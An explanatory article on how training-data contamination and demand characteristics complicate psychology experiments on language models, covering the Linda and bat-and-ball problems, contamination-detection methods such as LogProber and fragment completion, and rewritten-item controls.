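# Training-data contamination and demand characteristics in psychology experiments on language models

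## Why can a textbook result from a language model mislead?

In psychology experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers give a model a task that psychologists devised for people and compare its answers with human ones. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) proposed the name "machine psychology" for this work in their paper *Machine Psychology*. The aim is more to learn how a model arrives at its answers than to score it. Most of the studies borrow a paradigm, a standard experimental procedure that many earlier studies have used.

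The Linda problem is a typical case. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she majored in philosophy. They then say whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that 85% of participants chose the feminist bank teller. That answer cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge the probability by how well Linda fits the type. A language model that also picks the feminist bank teller may seem to take the same shortcut, but its answer alone does not show that it does.

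But the model has almost certainly met Linda before, together with the figure of 85% and the reason why the popular answer is wrong.

### How the tasks get into the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in many of the early studies, has 175 billion weights and learned from hundreds of billions of words from books and the internet. Training doesn't distinguish facts about the world from the wording of a test, and the model gets better at continuing passages that appear often in its training data.

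Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *LogProber*, point out that psychology's famous tests are short, few in number and used repeatedly in papers and forums, so most language models have memorized them. Copies also appear outside psychology. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a machine-learning paper, includes Linda's description, both options, the 85% figure and the inequality that makes the popular answer a fallacy, all within about a page. Jeffrey Brown and Christopher Ferguson, whose abstract appears in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, note that errors in introductory textbooks tend to make psychological research look more consistent than it is. A model that reproduced the textbook version might therefore show a cleaner effect than a new group of people would.

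Contamination is the presence in training text of a test's items, correct answers, procedure or published results. It can have two effects on a model. The first is item memorisation, where the model can reproduce the wording or answer of a specific item, especially the canonical item (the textbook version in its original or nearly original wording). In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), five of six models could reproduce questions and answer options from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, verbatim or nearly so. The second is paradigm knowledge, a general grasp of what an experiment looks like and what it usually finds, whatever the wording. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found both effects in tests of 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the items and could also use the scoring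 schemes to choose answers that reached a target score, which takes more than remembering the wording.

The obvious remedy is a novel-stimulus control, a version with the same structure as the canonical item but with content the model is unlikely to have seen. However, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a minor variation on a task in the training data might reasonably count as contaminated too. In the Linda problem, for example, changing Linda's name and making her a librarian would remove very little of the contamination.

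### Contamination can push either way

Contamination raises a model's score on an ordinary exam, but it can raise or lower the score on a psychology task because the training text contains both the correct answer and the typical human error.

In an early study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems as short written scenarios. It answered six correctly, and all twelve answers counted as human-like under a generous rule that accepted both correct answers and mistakes that people commonly make. On the Linda problem, GPT-3 made the common mistake. On Wason's card selection task, where the subject must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, it chose A and 7, the correct pair, which most people miss. Discussions of these tasks include both the correct answers and the common mistakes, so memory of text could account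 for any of the twelve answers. When Binz and Schulz listed the same four cards in a different order, GPT-3 chose A and K. They concluded that the scenarios alone could not settle whether the model was reasoning or parroting.

A correct answer from a model is no easier to interpret than a human-like error. Hagendorff and colleagues noted in 2024 that many human-like biases of earlier models had largely vanished from the newest ones. They said the newer models could have become better at reasoning, or the tests could have leaked into their training data.

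Exposure to a question does not by itself teach a model the right answer. Yax and colleagues trained a small model on reworded items from the cognitive reflection test, which consists of short arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. Training on the questions alone made them familiar to the model but did not improve its accuracy. Training it only to produce the answers improved accuracy, though the wording of the questions still registered as unfamiliar.

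A model could also acquire a human shortcut from text without ever reading about the experiment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced the cognitive biases of language models mainly to pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, and much less to the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Pretraining text includes both psychology papers about shortcuts and ordinary writing by the many people who use them, and the finding is consistent with either source.

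### From behaviour to strategy

A strategy is the procedure that turns the information in a task into an answer. Nobody observes a strategy directly, in people or in language models. Hagendorff and colleagues describe how experimental psychologists infer one by designing a task in which a subject with a certain capacity or representation would behave differently from a subject without it. The inference is only as good as the control conditions, which have to rule out other ways of producing the same behaviour.

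Often the rival strategies are precise enough to write down as equations. Model fitting means estimating the parameters of a mathematical model of decision-making from a subject's responses. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate it with a person who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The person might follow a win-stay-lose-shift rule, repeating a choice after a payout and switching after a loss. Or the person might keep a running value *Q* for each machine and update the chosen one after every play:

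*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 for a payout and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. Another parameter, β, controls how strongly the person favours the machine with the higher value. The researcher looks for the α and β that best fit the recorded choices, then compares the rules, penalising more complicated ones.

Win-stay-lose-shift, applied without error, chooses the better machine 80% of the time, and so does a slow value-learner with β of about 2.3. But after a loss on the better machine, win-stay-lose-shift always switches, whereas a value-learner with α = 0.1 plays the same machine again about 77% of the time. An overall percentage is therefore poor evidence of strategy, so psychologists look for trials on which the candidate strategies predict different choices.

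Researchers now also apply the technique to language models. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) describes people and models with the same four fitted variables. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* compares the judgements of three language models with seven existing cognitive models. The language models mostly credited agents for how much they did, while people credited them for how hard they tried or could have tried.

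Wilson and Collins insist that researchers should fit serious competitors as well as the model they favour. When the subject is a language model, researchers can easily overlook one competing explanation, that it is reproducing results it has read. If a language model had memorised typical human choices, the equation that best describes humans would fit its choices very well, but the fit would be no evidence of how it produced them.

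This alternative explanation seldom arises with human subjects, because psychologists try to recruit people who do not know the study and often conceal its purpose as well. A psychology student who has had a lecture on the Linda problem is a poor subject for it. A language model is in a similar position, because its training data contains many discussions of the problem.

### Demand characteristics

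Knowing about a study can also affect subjects' behaviour by suggesting to them what the experimenter wants. The classic account is Martin Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne had noticed how much people will do once they have agreed to be in an experiment. When he asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, while others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked where to do them.

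Orne thought that subjects want the study to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and respond in a way that supports the hypothesis. He called the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, how the experimenter recruits and instructs people, the look of the laboratory, and the procedure itself, as the subject understands it from what they already know. If students take a test before and after a treatment, for example, any of them can guess that the experimenter expects a change. Orne did not think the response was mostly deliberate or that it always favoured the hypothesis. He suspected that when the purpose is too obvious, subjects try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction. How much demand characteristics affect a given experiment was, he thought, an empirical question.

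Orne's explanation of demand characteristics relies on subjects' motives, such as a regard for science and a wish to be a good subject. A similar problem could arise in a language model without these motives. In the training text, a description of an experimental set-up usually comes shortly before a report of the usual result, so a prompt that resembles the set-up may make the model more likely to produce that result. Later training that rewards helpful answers could strengthen this tendency.

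Contamination is a property of the training text, fixed before the study begins, while demand characteristics come from the study and its wording. The two are easily confused because a model could hardly recognise an experiment without having read about experiments, but either can occur without the usual signs of the other. A model may give a memorised answer to a sum with no sign that it has identified a psychological test. A researcher may also write an entirely new item but open the prompt by announcing a study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The announcement may still influence the model's answer even though the item is new. Researchers can address this by disguising the task so that the subject cannot tell which experiment it belongs to, and by comparing named and blind conditions, in which the same task comes with or without a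 statement of the experiment being run.

### Four explanations of one answer

A model that picks the feminist bank teller may be using the same strategy as people, judging probability by how well the description fits.

A model may instead follow a different strategy that gives the same output, such as preferring whichever option is longer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) suggests that apparent anchoring may be a reasonable use of the evidence. If a question asks for the price of an invented commodity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so a model that returns it may not be biased, even though its answer looks like a strong version of the human bias.

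A language model that reproduces a textbook result may be recalling the item or its published result, or it may be acting out what the experiment is expected to show, with no memory of that particular item. Bose distinguishes the two in a discussion of framing, the finding that people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. If the model recalls the textbook figure, the effect should be largest on the textbook scenario. A model that has learned a general script, roughly that framing experiments yield a difference between gains and losses, could produce the effect just as well on a new scenario. New items are therefore a good test for recall but a weak one for acting out.

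The four can also occur in the same model. A model might recall the correct answer to the Linda problem, use a human-like shortcut on an unfamiliar variant, and respond in a third way when the prompt mentions Kahneman.

### How much an effect should change one's mind

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, a book chapter from November, argue that psychology's behavioural methods suit language models because psychologists developed them to study minds without direct access to the brain. They set out the inference in Bayesian terms that make no assumption about the kind of system under study. They also say that what a researcher should believe beforehand depends on how these models perceive and interact with the world, which they call the model's "umwelt". Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, give the formula. They are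 writing about consciousness, but they state it for any hidden property *C* and observed behaviour *B*:

P(*C* | *B*) = P(*B* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*B*)

P(*C*) is the prior, the probability of the property before seeing the behaviour. P(*B* | *C*) is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the property is present. A psychologist who tests a student starts with a high prior that the student thinks much as other people do. The prior is lower for a language model, so the same answer justifies less confidence that the model has the property.

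To compare two explanations of a result, we multiply their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to be using the same strategy as people or recalling the answer from its training data, and that each explanation predicts the human answer to the canonical Linda problem with probability 0.9. If the model gives that answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay even. Running the same item a thousand times would not help, because both explanations predict the whole run equally well.

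Now suppose the effect has a 0.8 probability of appearing on new items if the model uses a shared strategy, but only 0.2 if it relies on recall. Starting from even odds, the odds become 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, in favour of the shared strategy if the effect appears, and 4 to 1 against it if the effect doesn't.

Suppose that a third explanation, acting out, also predicts the effect on new items with probability 0.8, and that all three explanations start at one third. After the effect appears, recall falls to about 11%, while the shared strategy and acting out each rise to about 44%. Although the experiment counts against recall, the shared strategy is still less likely than not.

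Recall is a plausible explanation for a language model's answers on a test with three or twelve items, all of them in print, because storing so few answers is trivial. Philosophers have long imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies, and Palminteri and Wu argue that no physical machine could store enough of them to respond promptly to virtually any question. That is a good argument against recall when the questions are open-ended, but it doesn't apply to short, published tests.

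*CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine cognition, gives a better reason for doubt. Its researchers showed models the materials of published experiments and asked for the title of the source paper. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gave the exact title 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%, and recognition alone did not seem to affect how well a model matched the human data. In a subset of 15 experiments, new human participants also came closer to the original human averages than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did, with a mean R² (a measure of agreement that is 1 when the match is perfect) of 0.84 against 0.62. A model that reproduced the published averages would have beaten the new participants. Wholesale recall is therefore a poor explanation of how models behave across published experiments in general, but it may still explain how they behave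 on the famous tasks. Failing to name a paper is also weak evidence that a model does not know the experiment, since many people who know the Linda problem well could not name the article it comes from.

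## How can one tell whether a model has seen the test before?

When Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, they could say only that its training data might have included the famous scenarios they used. Researchers now have more direct ways to check. Some methods need only the text a model produces. Others need the probabilities it assigns to each token, or the training text, which most AI companies keep private.

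### Completing an item from a fragment

The simplest check is to cut a test item partway through, give the model the first part as plain text, and have it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the continuation matches the missing part word for word, the model has probably seen the item before.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginnings of problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and checked whether they could complete them. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, supplied the rest of the question exactly (it is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power) and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors. Given the first 60% of each problem, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics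 completed 54.6% of them exactly, while Llama completed 3.8%. Neither model exactly completed any problem from a newer set, LiveMathBench, so skill at guessing how mathematics problems end does not explain the gap.

The check becomes unreliable when little of the item is left to complete. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran it on seven open-weight models, counting close matches as well as exact ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems that had eight words or fewer to go, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25. The start of a problem often determines its end. When the models received 80% of each problem from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition held after all seven came out, their completions matched exactly in 6.2% of attempts. AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n". The models produced no exact matches when they received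 60% of the text or less.

Psychology items are often so short that a model could guess the missing text. The best-known item in the cognitive reflection test has 23 words. In it, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, and the reader has to work out the price of the ball. Cutting the item at 60% leaves the model only nine words to complete, "than the ball. How much does the ball cost?", which someone who had never seen the problem could easily supply. Anand suggests leaving at least 15 words, so the model would have to continue from "A bat and a ball cost £1.10 in". If it then produced the rest exactly, including the £1.00 difference, guessing would be a poor explanation.

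Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are harder to check this way. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), the researcher has to give them 80% of a question, because with less they start answering it instead of continuing it. But Anand found that at 80%, even exact matches include false positives.

Anand also reports a likely case of the opposite error. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a small reasoning model by further training the mathematical version of Qwen2.5. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the new model completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly, whereas Wu and colleagues found that its parent completed 54.6%. The extra training may have removed the verbatim recall but kept any advantage the exposure had given.

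One of Anand's remedies is to count a completion as evidence of contamination only if models from other families fail to produce it, which removes most of the endings that anyone could guess. This works when one company's training data contains a test and another's doesn't. But nearly every model has probably been trained on the Linda and bat-and-ball problems, so for those tests the comparison would discard real evidence of contamination.

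An exact completion does not prove that the training data contained that exact text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. In psychology experiments, only the predictable passages would be false alarms, because a near-copy of a test item is also contamination.

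Other versions of the check hide a single word, or ask the model to pick the original wording from among altered copies. The strength of their evidence for memory depends heavily on the baseline. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, GPT-4o restored the hidden word in 62.1% of 513 MMLU questions. The paper compares this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, the probability of drawing the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. But a reader who has never seen a question can often guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the comparison exaggerates the evidence for memory.

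For a better baseline, *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) included unpublished descriptions, written by the researchers, in its multiple-choice quiz about descriptions of places. GPT-6 Luna gave the original wording an average probability of 0.278 for published descriptions and 0.276 for unpublished ones, both slightly above the 0.25 expected by chance. Since the two figures are nearly equal, the small excess seems to come from something about the style of the unaltered text rather than from memory.

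### How familiar is the question's own wording?

Yax and colleagues designed their method, LogProber, for short questions of the kind psychologists use. The question doesn't have to be cut in two, but the researcher needs access to the model's token probabilities. The researcher feeds in the question, records the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.99 contributes about −0.01, and one with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.6. The running total keeps falling if the text is new, but soon levels off if the model has memorized it, because the model then predicts almost every token after the first few with near certainty.

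The first version of LogProber fitted a curve to the running total:

*f*(*x*) = −*A*(1 − *e*^(−*Bx*))

Here *x* is the position in the question, *A* is the depth at which the curve levels off, and *B* is how quickly it gets there. A small *A* and a large *B* suggest that the model has seen the question. The current version reduces the curve to one number, the Safe Score. Its pseudocode sorts the log-probabilities from lowest to highest, divides each by the length of the question, adds them up cumulatively, reverses the sign of the resulting area, and takes the logarithm. Yax and colleagues treat a score below 1 as a sign of contamination, a threshold they chose because it worked well in nearly all their experiments.

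LogProber uses how well a model predicts the wording of a question, rather than its confidence in the answer, because a model can be confident in an answer without having seen the question in training. Many models will answer with near certainty that the next character in 17817817817817 is 8, although that exact question is very unlikely to be in their training data. If a model hasn't seen a question, its wording is much harder to predict than an answer like this.

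To test the method, Yax and colleagues compared seven published cognitive-reflection items with seven new ones that had the same structure. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, became one about a scarf and a hat that cost €220 together, with the scarf costing €210 more than the hat. They used Llama 1 7B, a Meta model that was finished before they wrote the new items. The old items had an average Safe Score of −0.40, below the threshold, and the new ones averaged 2.64, above it. The three oldest items, which have circulated most widely, showed the strongest signs of earlier exposure.

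Some other difference between the two sets, such as clumsier wording in the new one, could also explain this result. So Yax and colleagues deliberately contaminated Llama by training it on 52,000 ordinary instructions mixed with the new items and their answers, with each item presented 30 times. The new items' average score fell from 2.98 to −0.83, although their wording had not changed.

LogProber's main weakness is that it can miss contamination when a model has learned the answers but the questions still look unfamiliar, as happened in the experiment. Standard instruction training often has this effect because it trains the model to predict the response but not the question before it. If a test leaked into such data, the model's score on the test could rise without changing the Safe Score.

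A method called CDD instead has the model answer the same question 50 times and treats near-identical answers as a sign of contamination. Yax and colleagues compared the two methods on a Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on some MMLU questions but not others. CDD flagged every question, seen or unseen, because the model was confident about all of them, while LogProber classified 98% correctly. But when they repeated the training with much smaller changes to the model's weights, LogProber caught only 13% of the questions the model had seen. A good Safe Score is therefore weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen a question than a bad score is that it has.

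### Knowing a test without knowing its wording

A psychometric questionnaire has items and a scoring key, and a model can have learned one without the other. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* measured how well 21 models had learned each, using only the models' answers. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese Qwen and GLM families. The four questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism).

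The first measure, item memorisation, tests whether the model can reproduce an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, and whether it can fill in a hidden keyword. The second, evaluation memorisation, tests whether the model can match each item to the trait that item measures and give the score for each possible response. The third, target score matching, tests whether the model can choose the response that earns a given score.

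| Measure | Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item memorisation | Reproduce the item (similarity of meaning) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Item memorisation | Fill in the keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | no clean baseline |
| Evaluation memorisation | Match item to trait (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Evaluation memorisation | Score the responses (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
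| Target score matching | Earn a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 |

The baseline for reproducing an item is the similarity between the item and a general description of its trait. The other baselines are what random guessing would give on a questionnaire with five traits and five-point responses.

The average model's attempts to reproduce items were no closer to the originals than the general description was, so there is little sign that most of these models know the wording. GPT-5's score of 0.56, however, is good evidence of exposure, because an item's number gives no clue to its content. Signs of contamination were stronger for the Big Five and values questionnaires, which are also the most cited. Even so, the models' attempts at the values items were on average slightly less similar to the originals (0.37) than the general descriptions were (0.41).

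The near-perfect matching of items to traits is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. Anyone who knows what "reserved" means can guess that an item about being reserved measures extraversion, without having seen the questionnaire. Much the same is true of choosing the high-scoring response. It would be fairer to compare the model with people who know the language but not the questionnaire than with random guessing. Whatever its source, this knowledge is a problem for researchers who use the questionnaires, because a model that can tell how each response is scored could produce almost any profile.

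### Searching the training text

If the developer has published the training data, researchers can search it for the item itself. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a system for finding exact strings in very large collections of text. To check a test question, it takes a 50-character string starting at each successive word and calculates

η = number of strings that occur in the corpus / total number of strings

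A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

A search like this finds copies but not paraphrases. The scarf-and-hat problem needs the same arithmetic as the bat-and-ball problem, but the two have no 50-character string in common. The scarf problem could therefore count as clean even if the corpus contained many copies of the bat-and-ball problem.

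In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice using Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the item. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

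They first turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked out the passages closest to each test item. They then used one of Google's Gemini models to identify which of these were real duplicates, and a stronger one to check the matches it found. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the programming-contest problems from CodeForces. These are probably underestimates, since the search covered so little of the pretraining data.

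The Olmo team had already filtered its data for test items. To see why the filter had missed so much, Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, which looks for shared 50-character strings, was the most effective, catching 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. Most of them look for a shared run of words or characters, which a paraphrase may not contain.

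The figure of 100% may not apply to psychology, because some MBPP exercises are so basic that any large collection of code would include something equivalent. But teachers, bloggers and researchers have been rewriting the famous psychology tasks for decades, so a developer's assurance that it has filtered out test items is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen these tasks.

### Seen before, but answered from memory?

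A model that has seen a test item may still have worked out the answer. The clearest evidence comes from comparing similar models trained with and without the test items, as *Hubble* (2025) does. On MUNCH, a test of metaphor understanding, its models scored above 96% even when the items had not been added to the training data. Adding them improved accuracy further on items that appeared more than 16 times. Most of the correct answers therefore didn't depend on memory of the items, and finding the items in the training data would not have shown how the models answered them.

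Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the right answer after reading only part of a question. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the mathematical Qwen model answered 53.6% correctly, and Llama 2.4%. It is hard to see how Qwen could do this without having seen the problems. But in the example about powers of 2, Qwen recalled the rest of the question and then wrote out a solution. The final answer, 7, doesn't show whether Qwen remembered that solution too or worked it out afresh.

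A model may also be unable to recall an item that was in its training data. Anand searched the data of Olmo 3's predecessor for 15-word extracts from the MATH-500 problems. Olmo 3 closely completed only one of the 28 problems whose extracts appeared in a large collection of ordinary web text, but 16 of the 163 whose extracts appeared in neither that collection nor the predecessor's data. The predecessor's data is an imperfect guide to what Olmo 3 was trained on, but the result suggests that most of the model's close completions were good guesses.

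A model may have relevant experience of a test item even if it has never seen that item. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on paraphrases of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the paraphrased half and the other half. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed paraphrases into the training data at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP, which was four paraphrases of each item per 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the untouched half was then 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without paraphrases. However, paraphrases barely helped on a set of logic puzzles.

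In *Hubble*, by contrast, adding one of two nearly identical items to the training data did not make the models better at the other. The kind of training text may explain the difference. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked solutions, which can teach a method, whereas a bare question and answer may teach only the answer. If so, psychology's famous tasks are more like the MuSR paraphrases, because textbooks and articles usually explain why the tempting answer is wrong.

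A negative result from LogProber can be misleading for the same reason. In *Centaur*, Binz and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, and ran LogProber on the opening text of each one. They found no evidence of contamination. But they had written the prompts themselves, so much of the exact wording was probably new to the model even when the experiment was famous. One famous example was the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks and gradually learn to avoid the ones that lose money overall. Every sentence of that prompt could be new to a model that had already learned from its training data how people usually behave in the task. To check for this, researchers have to change the task and see whether the usual result persists, or ask the model which experiment it is in.

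## What does rewriting the items reveal?

If a model is relying on its memory of a test item, rewriting the item should change its answers. How much a researcher can learn depends on what the rewrite changes. There are five main kinds of novel-stimulus control.

| Control | What changes | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changes | Names, objects or numbers | Dependence on the original wording | Matching the rewrite to the familiar item |
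| Generated trials | A program draws new values for each trial | Memory of particular trials | Knowledge of the procedure and its usual results |
| Invented content | The whole scenario, sometimes with made-up words | Memory of the item and of facts about its subject | Knowledge of the paradigm |
| Answer-changing edits | A word or two, so that the old answer is wrong | Recall of the old answer, if the model gives the new one | The reason for any failure |
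| Studies newer than the model | The entire study | Memory of its items and results | Knowledge of similar, older studies |

### Linda and the conjunction rule

In the Linda problem, most people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the full description, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student and took part in antinuclear demonstrations, which encourages this judgment.

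But if *T* stands for being a bank teller and *F* for being an active feminist, then

P(*T* and *F*) = P(*T*) × P(*F* | *T*)

P(*F* | *T*), the probability that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller, can't be more than 1, so the probability that she is both, P(*T*) × P(*F* | *T*), can't be more than P(*T*). If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 90% chance that she is a feminist if so, the probability of both is 4.5%.

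Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether models that solve such problems depend on the famous wording. They wrote 500 new conjunction problems with the help of GPT-4 and put each one to a model twice, once after the Linda problem as a worked example and once after a similar example about a man called Bob. A model that uses the logic of the example should do equally well after either.

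Each question therefore gives a pair of results, and the test that Jiang and colleagues used, McNemar's test, looks only at the pairs that disagree. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs of questions, and solves 30 only in the original version and 10 only in the rewrite. The other 160 pairs, where it got both right or both wrong, don't favour either version. If the rewrite made no difference, each of the 40 disagreements would be like the toss of a fair coin, so about 20 should go each way. The standardised difference is

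*z* = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

Accuracy differs by 20 questions in 200, or 10 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than twice in a thousand studies. The test doesn't measure how important the gap is, because with enough questions a difference of one point would also be significant.

Jiang and colleagues tested nine models (three from OpenAI, three from Meta, two from Anthropic and one from Mistral), each with and without an instruction to think step by step. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the model did significantly better after Linda than after Bob. Without the instruction, Mistral Large solved 286 problems only after Linda and 18 only after Bob, a difference in accuracy of 54 percentage points. GPT-4o, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, showed no real difference without the instruction, solving 14 only after Linda and 18 only after Bob. With the instruction,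 it solved 64 only after Linda and 22 only after Bob.

The result is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because the two examples differ in more than the name. Bob is 29, studied environmental science and volunteers at park clean-ups, and the question is whether he works for a renewable energy company, or works for one and belongs to an environmental group. The correct answer also comes first in the Linda example and second in Bob's. According to the paper's appendix, the templates for 400 of the 500 test problems put the correct option first. Unless a later step shuffled the options, a model that copied the position of the answer in the example would do better after the Linda example, even if the Linda problem was not in its training data.

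Another experiment in the paper reveals more about how the models went wrong. Jiang and colleagues took 400 new problems and replaced the extra detail in the longer option with an irrelevant one. In their illustration, a man is passionate about his cultural heritage, and the longer option changes from a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation to one who is learning the ukulele. With no worked example, GPT-4o solved 360 of the 400 problems only when the detail was irrelevant, and 5 only when it was relevant.

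Jiang and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that the models reason, and a model that applied the conjunction rule would not have been swayed. But we would also expect this result from a model that judges probability by how well a description fits, which is how the human error is usually explained. The problems were new, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have recalled the answers. After three worked examples, it solved almost every problem in both versions.

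All nine models are now old. In autumn 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues repeated the test with Jev, a model built for fast decisions that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). Jev was right in all 500 responses on the original conjunction task. On an edited version, which again asked whether a person had a certain job or had that job and belonged to an activist group, it was wrong in all 500, with average confidence of about 95%.

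But the 500 responses are repeated answers to one question, so the contrast rests on only two items. To see whether it was typical, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more conjunction problems that varied in subject, wording, plausibility and language. Jev was wrong in 54% of its responses. It always solved 11 of the problems and always failed 9, and on two problems its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the options swapped places. For two of these 30 problems picked at random, there is an 11% chance that Jev always solved the first and always failed the second. The contrast between the original and the edited task could therefore be ordinary variation between items, and Imperatrice and colleagues are right that it doesn't establish memorisation.

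The framing task showed a more telling difference. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when the options are described as gains and a gamble when the same options are described as losses. Jev nearly always chose the certain option, but on the original task, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points, as the human effect would predict. On the edited task, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. However, money already spent on a project made Jev slightly more favourable to further investment in both versions, as it tends to do with people. Each comparison again involves only one original and one edited scenario.

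### Written scenarios and generated trials

A single scenario is easy to memorise, and it is hard to tell from a single answer how the model reached it. Binz and Schulz had run into both problems with GPT-3. They reordered the cards in Wason's task. They also altered a problem in which 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, by asking how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%. In the bat-and-ball problem, they told it that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, and it still answered that the ball cost $0.10.

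Binz and Schulz then used tasks that a program can generate trial by trial. In one, GPT-3 made over 13,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The largest version did better than chance, but not as well as people. To look for human biases, however, they used the comparisons from Kahneman and Tversky's original work on risky choice. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases, including the framing effect. But these comparisons are about as famous as the Linda problem, so this result, like those from the written scenarios, may reflect the training data.

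The horizon task is better protected. In each game, the player chooses repeatedly between two options with variable payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, after which the player has either one free choice or six. With six, people have more reason to learn about the options, so they choose more randomly and deliberately try the option they have seen less often.

GPT-3 did slightly better than people overall. Its average regret, or how far the chosen option fell short of the best one, was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. But its first free choice was no more random in long games than in short ones, and Binz and Schulz found no sign that it deliberately sought out the less familiar option. It therefore reached a human-level score with a different strategy from people's. It probably wasn't recalling the published findings either, since a model acting on what it had read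 about the task should have explored more in the long games.

GPT-3 is of historical interest now, but the design is still useful because new trials are easy to generate, and there can be enough of them to tell strategies apart. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) have since applied a similar idea to written scenarios in *The Bias is in the Details*. They worked with psychologists on 220 decision scenarios covering eight biases, and generated many variants from templates. Across 2.8 million responses, the 45 models gave answers consistent with the biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, so biased answers are not confined to a dozen textbook items. But the questions were multiple choice, and even a model that answered at random would sometimes pick the biased option, so the low end of the range is little evidence of bias.

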